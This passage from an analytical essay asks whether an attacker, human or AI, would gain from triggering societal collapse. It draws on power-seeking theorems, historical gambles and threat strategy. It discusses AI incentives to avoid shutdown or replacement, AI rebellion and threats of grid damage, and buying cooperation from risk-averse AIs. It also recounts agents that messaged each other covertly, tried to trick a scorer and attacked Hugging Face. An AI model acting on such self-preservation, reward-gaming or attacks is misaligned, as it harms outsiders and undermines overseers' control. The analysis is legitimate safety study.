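An attacker that expected to survive a collapse would still need a reason to cause one. Most things people or AI systems might want are harder to get in a ruined society than in a working one. A manufacturer needs customers, a scientist needs laboratories, and a thief needs goods to steal. Premise 4 of the trigger argument, that the attacker would be satisfied with many kinds of ruin, is therefore true only of attackers with unusual goals or in unusual circumstances.

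### Keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a mathematical model to study which actions suit many different goals. In the model, an agent chooses actions to move between a finite number of states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning each state a number, which is the reward the agent receives there.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can never leave its present state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3, and with n states to choose from it gets n/(n + 1).

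Their main theorem compares two actions at a fork, for an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run. It has two conditions:

- The lasting outcomes available after one action must include a copy of those available after the other, once the states are relabelled.
- The agent's remaining outcomes must not share any states with these two sets.

If both hold, most reward functions favour the action that leaves more outcomes open. To define "most", Turner and colleagues take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each action.

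Shutdown is the clearest example of an action that removes options. If a ghost catches the player in Pac-Man, the game ends in a single final state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's normal scoring. In a much smaller example, the agent can remain for ever in any of four states, including shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that at least half of the shuffled versions of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this lower bound to three-quarters.

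These results are usually cited as a reason to worry that AI systems will seek power, but they also count against causing a random collapse. Suppose an agent could steer a working society into any of ten lasting conditions, or trigger a collapse that always leads to the same ruined condition. If the rewards for these 11 outcomes are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the collapse is the best choice for one reward function in 11.

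Now suppose the collapse could lead to any of a huge number of conditions, at random. The expected reward of the collapse is then very close to 1/2, so the agent prefers it only if all ten other conditions are worth less than that. This holds for (1/2)^10 of the reward functions, or about one in a thousand. An uncontrolled collapse suits fewer goals than a predictable one because the agent has to accept an average result instead of choosing the best. An agent that waits can also usually trigger the collapse later, but it can't undo a collapse that has happened.

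Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, warns against relying on counts like these. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, even if the agent only counts sheep. A sophisticated AI would presumably realise that these states are all much the same. Splitting ruin into a million kinds would distort this count too, as it did the count of outcomes in bits, because most goals would seem to favour ruin if the attacker could choose among them.

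Thorstad also points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut itself down, no matter how many of the shuffled versions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues accept that some versions are more likely than others in practice, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their proofs cover only agents that always make the best choice in a finite environment, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect that an arbitrary goal will not favour collapse, but it can't show what goals a particular AI has.

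The result also depends on treating shutdown as a state whose reward could be high or low, like any other. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives death a reward of zero, so an agent avoids death if its other rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. If a designer subtracts 2 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1, the agent still ranks the living states in the same order but now prefers death to all of them. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid a collapse that destroyed it.

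### Power compared with a rival's

Turner and colleagues measure what an agent can achieve in absolute terms and treat everyone else as part of its surroundings. They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking this kind of power leads an agent to disempower others. This gap matters because the result of a conflict often depends on the two sides' relative strength.

Suppose an actor has 10 units of resources and its rival has 90. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, and the winner takes everything that is left. The weaker actor has a 10 percent chance of winning 100 units, for an average of 10. If a collapse reduced both sides to 5 units, the weaker actor would have a 50 percent chance of winning 10, for an average of only 5. An actor that wants resources should therefore avoid the collapse, but the collapse would make an actor that cares only about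 winning five times as likely to succeed.

A rival can also take away options directly. If it would block nine of the ten things an actor might do, a collapse that removed the rival and left three of the ten possible would increase the actor's options from one to three.

A collapse that disabled everyone would be less attractive. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humanity might reduce the agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with. For example, an AI that could profit from trade would lose its trading partners.

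### Gambling when defeat is likely

An actor that is losing may prefer almost any change to the present course of events. Suppose an actor thinks a collapse would give it a 5 percent chance of getting what it wants. Triggering the collapse improves its chances if they would otherwise be 2 percent, but makes them much worse if they would otherwise be 40 percent. The weaker actor might believe that disorder would improve its chances without being able to say how it would succeed.

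This comparison assumes that failure is equally bad in both cases. Let success be worth 1, failure in a working society 0, and failure in a ruined society −c. The weaker actor then prefers the collapse only if

0.05 − 0.95c > 0.02

which requires c to be less than about 0.03. An actor that would much rather lose in a working society than in a ruined one will therefore hold back, and even a mild preference is enough if it exceeds about 3 percent of the value of winning. A defeated politician who still wants food, heating and a safe place to live would easily meet this condition. The gamble appeals mainly to actors for whom defeat is already about as bad as anything that could happen to them.

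In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) explain how leaders can get into this position during a war. The public knows less than its leader about whether the war was a good idea, so it judges the leader by the result. The threat of removal from office discourages reckless wars, but a leader who would be removed for ending a losing war has a reason to keep fighting, even when a well-informed public would stop.

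Civil wars can create the same incentive. Prorok (2018), in *Led Astray*, argues that leaders who bear responsibility for a civil war expect worse punishment if they do badly, so they have reason to prolong it in the hope of a better outcome. Soldiers and civilians suffer most of the harm from continued fighting, so c in the calculation above can be close to zero for the leader even when it is enormous for the country.

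Germany's leaders took a similar gamble in January 1917, when they decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning. They expected this to bring the United States into the war but hoped Britain would run short of food first. Britain held out, and the United States declared war in April.

Continuing or widening a war is very different from triggering an uncontrolled collapse, because a leader who wants to stay in office needs the office to survive, and a general who wants to win needs an army that still receives food and orders. A collapse at home would give most losing leaders far less than the 5 percent chance in the example.

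### AIs that face replacement

An AI that expects its developer to replace it may resemble a leader who is about to lose office. Whether it has reason to gamble depends on its goal. Replacement is a complete defeat if the AI wants above all to keep running, but if it wants a result in the world, such as a cure for a disease, its successor may keep working towards it. The AI's chance of success without a gamble could then be closer to 40 percent than to 2 percent.

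The threat of termination can change how an agent treats risk even if its goal stays the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies agents that may be forcibly stopped when their resources run out, and examines when this makes them seek or avoid risk. Suppose an agent has five units and will be terminated tomorrow unless it has ten. A safe job yields two units, while a gamble has a 10 percent chance of yielding ten and otherwise yields nothing. Only the gamble can save the agent. Its owner, who does not face termination, would prefer the safe job because the gamble yields only one unit on average.

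Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI systems something to lose. Developers would pay them for cooperating and train them to be risk-averse, so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before. In the main example, an AI values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

If a risk-averse AI rebels, it has a 50 percent chance of almost unlimited wealth and a 50 percent chance of nothing. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it for cooperating, it will cooperate for about $394. On a scale where unlimited wealth is worth 1 to the AI, the value of that payment multiplied by 0.51 is just over 0.5, the expected value of rebelling. If its rebellion had only a 5 percent chance of success, it would cooperate for about $10. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about the average amount it will receive, would need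 an offer of more than half of the universe's resources to give up the 50 percent chance.

Without the payment, risk aversion would not prevent the gamble. An AI that will end up with nothing unless it succeeds will choose a 5 percent chance of success over a 2 percent chance, however risk-averse it is, because a higher chance of the better result is preferable under any attitude to risk. For risk aversion to deter an AI that faces deletion, the AI would therefore need to believe that it could use the payment before it is deleted, or that someone would spend the money on its goal afterwards.

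Forethought accepts that the method could fail with an AI that is more confident of winning than of receiving its payment. An overly risk-averse AI might also steal a small sum it was almost certain to get instead of waiting for a larger but less certain wage. And paying an AI might only delay its rebellion until it is stronger.

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10 percent increase in a model's ethics score reduced its willingness to take risks by 2 to 8 percent. This suggests that developers can influence how models treat risk, but choices in economic tasks are only weak evidence of what a model would do if it expected to be deleted.

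### Removing an opponent

A goal that many different outcomes would satisfy, such as getting rid of an opponent, can be easier to achieve through disorder. In April 1917, Germany was fighting Russia in the east and Britain and France in the west. The tsar had abdicated a month earlier, but Russia's new government had stayed in the war. Germany arranged for Vladimir Lenin, the exiled leader of the Bolshevik party, to travel home from Switzerland by train through German territory. It also gave the Bolsheviks money, though historians disagree about how much they received and how much it helped.

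German officials wanted Russia out of the war. A Bolshevik government, a civil war or the disintegration of the Russian army could all have achieved that, so they did not need to know what kind of state would emerge. The Bolsheviks seized power in November 1917. In March 1918 they signed a peace treaty at Brest-Litovsk, giving up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, and Germany was able to move dozens of divisions to the western front.

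The benefit lasted about eight months. Germany kept roughly a million soldiers in the east to hold the territory it had gained, and lost the war in November 1918. The state Lenin founded became a far more dangerous enemy than the tsar's had been, and its army captured Berlin in 1945. Nobody in 1917 could have forecast this. Germany's aim was achievable partly because it was short-term. If Germany had wanted Russia to stay weak for 30 years, far fewer outcomes of the collapse would have achieved that.

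Germany's help for Lenin is an imperfect example of triggering a collapse without planning the outcome. Lenin had publicly called for an end to the war, so Germany had some idea of what helping him might lead to. Russia was also already in the middle of a revolution and might have stopped fighting without him. Most of the immediate disorder stayed on the Russian side of the front, but an attacker that shares power grids, banks and trade with its opponent would find it much harder to ruin the opponent without harming itself.

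### Threatening a collapse

A threat of collapse can be useful even to someone who doesn't want one. But carrying out the threat would hurt the person making it, so others may not believe it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way around this that he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". One side starts a process that might get out of hand and lets the danger continue until the other gives way. He later compared such contests to two climbers roped together. Neither would deliberately jump off the cliff, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where they might slip.

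Suppose each side would lose 100 in a disaster, and the concession that the threatener demands is worth 10 to each. If the victim refuses, the threatener has no reason to cause the disaster deliberately, because it would lose 100 and gain nothing. But the threatener might create a danger with a 5 percent chance of disaster each week. If the victim expects this to last three weeks, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The victim's expected loss is then about 14, so it does better to concede at once and lose 10.

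The threatener runs the same risk, however, so the threat benefits the threatener only if the victim gives in quickly. If the victim holds out for three weeks, the threatener's expected loss is also about 14, which is more than the concession is worth.

The threatener must also be able to stop the disaster, because the victim gains nothing by giving way if it might happen anyway. Germany's threat to bomb more Dutch cities after Rotterdam worked partly because the Dutch could prevent the bombing by surrendering. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships blockaded Cuba, and an accident at sea could have started a war that neither side wanted. Both leaders could still end the danger, and each gave the other a reason to do so. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles, and the United States privately promised to remove some of its own from Turkey.

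An attacker that wanted to use the threat of collapse in this way would have to create a danger real enough to persuade others without causing the collapse itself. It would therefore need a good estimate of the minimal critical shock and fine control over the size of its push, which takes far more knowledge than the trigger argument assumes.

A threat also reveals what the attacker can do. People who learn that an AI can disable the power grid may shut down the AI or fix the weakness it found. The AI might claim that shutting it down would set off the damage, but people would have less reason to give in if they doubted this, or doubted that the AI would hold off if they did what it wanted.

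### People who want destruction

Some people want destruction itself. The philosopher Émile Torres, who studies human extinction, has classified by motive the people who might destroy the world if they could. They include religious believers who hope violence will bring on a promised apocalypse, people who want to end all suffering by ending all life, radical environmentalists who see humanity or industry as a disease of the planet, and people with private grievances. As Bostrom argues, even a few such people could be dangerous if the means became easy to obtain.

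An uncontrolled collapse would not serve every goal. Someone who wants to end suffering would have reason to avoid a collapse that left survivors, because it would probably cause a great deal of suffering without ending it. That goal requires extinction, which is much harder to achieve.

Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground, also wanted a fairly specific outcome. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted a catastrophic world war that his followers would survive. An uncontrolled collapse could have killed them along with everyone else. The attack itself probably had a more immediate purpose, to disrupt the police raids the group expected. It killed more than a dozen people and injured many others, but the police raided the group's buildings within days and arrested Asahara two months later.

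The American terrorist Ted Kaczynski had a goal that fits the trigger argument much better. Between 1978 and 1995, he sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology, killing three. His manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), makes a version of the ceiling argument: nobody can design a new society in advance and expect it to work as intended. He therefore aimed only to destroy the industrial system, without trying to decide what should replace it. His bombs did nothing to bring down industry, so his case shows only that someone can hold such a goal.

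### Damage as a by-product

An actor might also cause a collapse while pursuing a goal that the collapse does not advance. In July 2026, AI systems caused harm in this way on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that required breaking into software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

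The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer judged their work so that they could trick it into passing them. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce answers it would accept, but they believed it would also check whether they had obtained those answers in the intended way. METR believes OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

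During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to trick the scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research. METR inferred these motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, and had to search more than a thousand long transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable. Its general account is therefore more reliable than its claims about any particular agent's motives.

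The incident was an intrusion into one company, and nothing suggests that it came close to causing a wider collapse. The agents also spent days working together and adjusting their methods, so they did not simply trigger something and wait. But the incident is good evidence that AI systems will sometimes harm outsiders in pursuit of a trivial goal, even when the harm brings them no benefit. The argument that collapse serves few goals offers little reassurance about systems that never consider whether their actions might cause one.

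Small risks add up across many such agents, as they do across repeated attacks. If 1,000 agents each independently took a 0.01 percent chance of causing a collapse, the chance of at least one collapse would be about 10 percent. The real chance per agent could be far lower, because an agent that isn't looking for a society's weak point is less likely to hit it. Agents that share information, as these did, would also tend to concentrate on the same targets, so their risks would not be independent. The danger would be greatest if the systems useful for their narrow aim were also ones many other people depended on.
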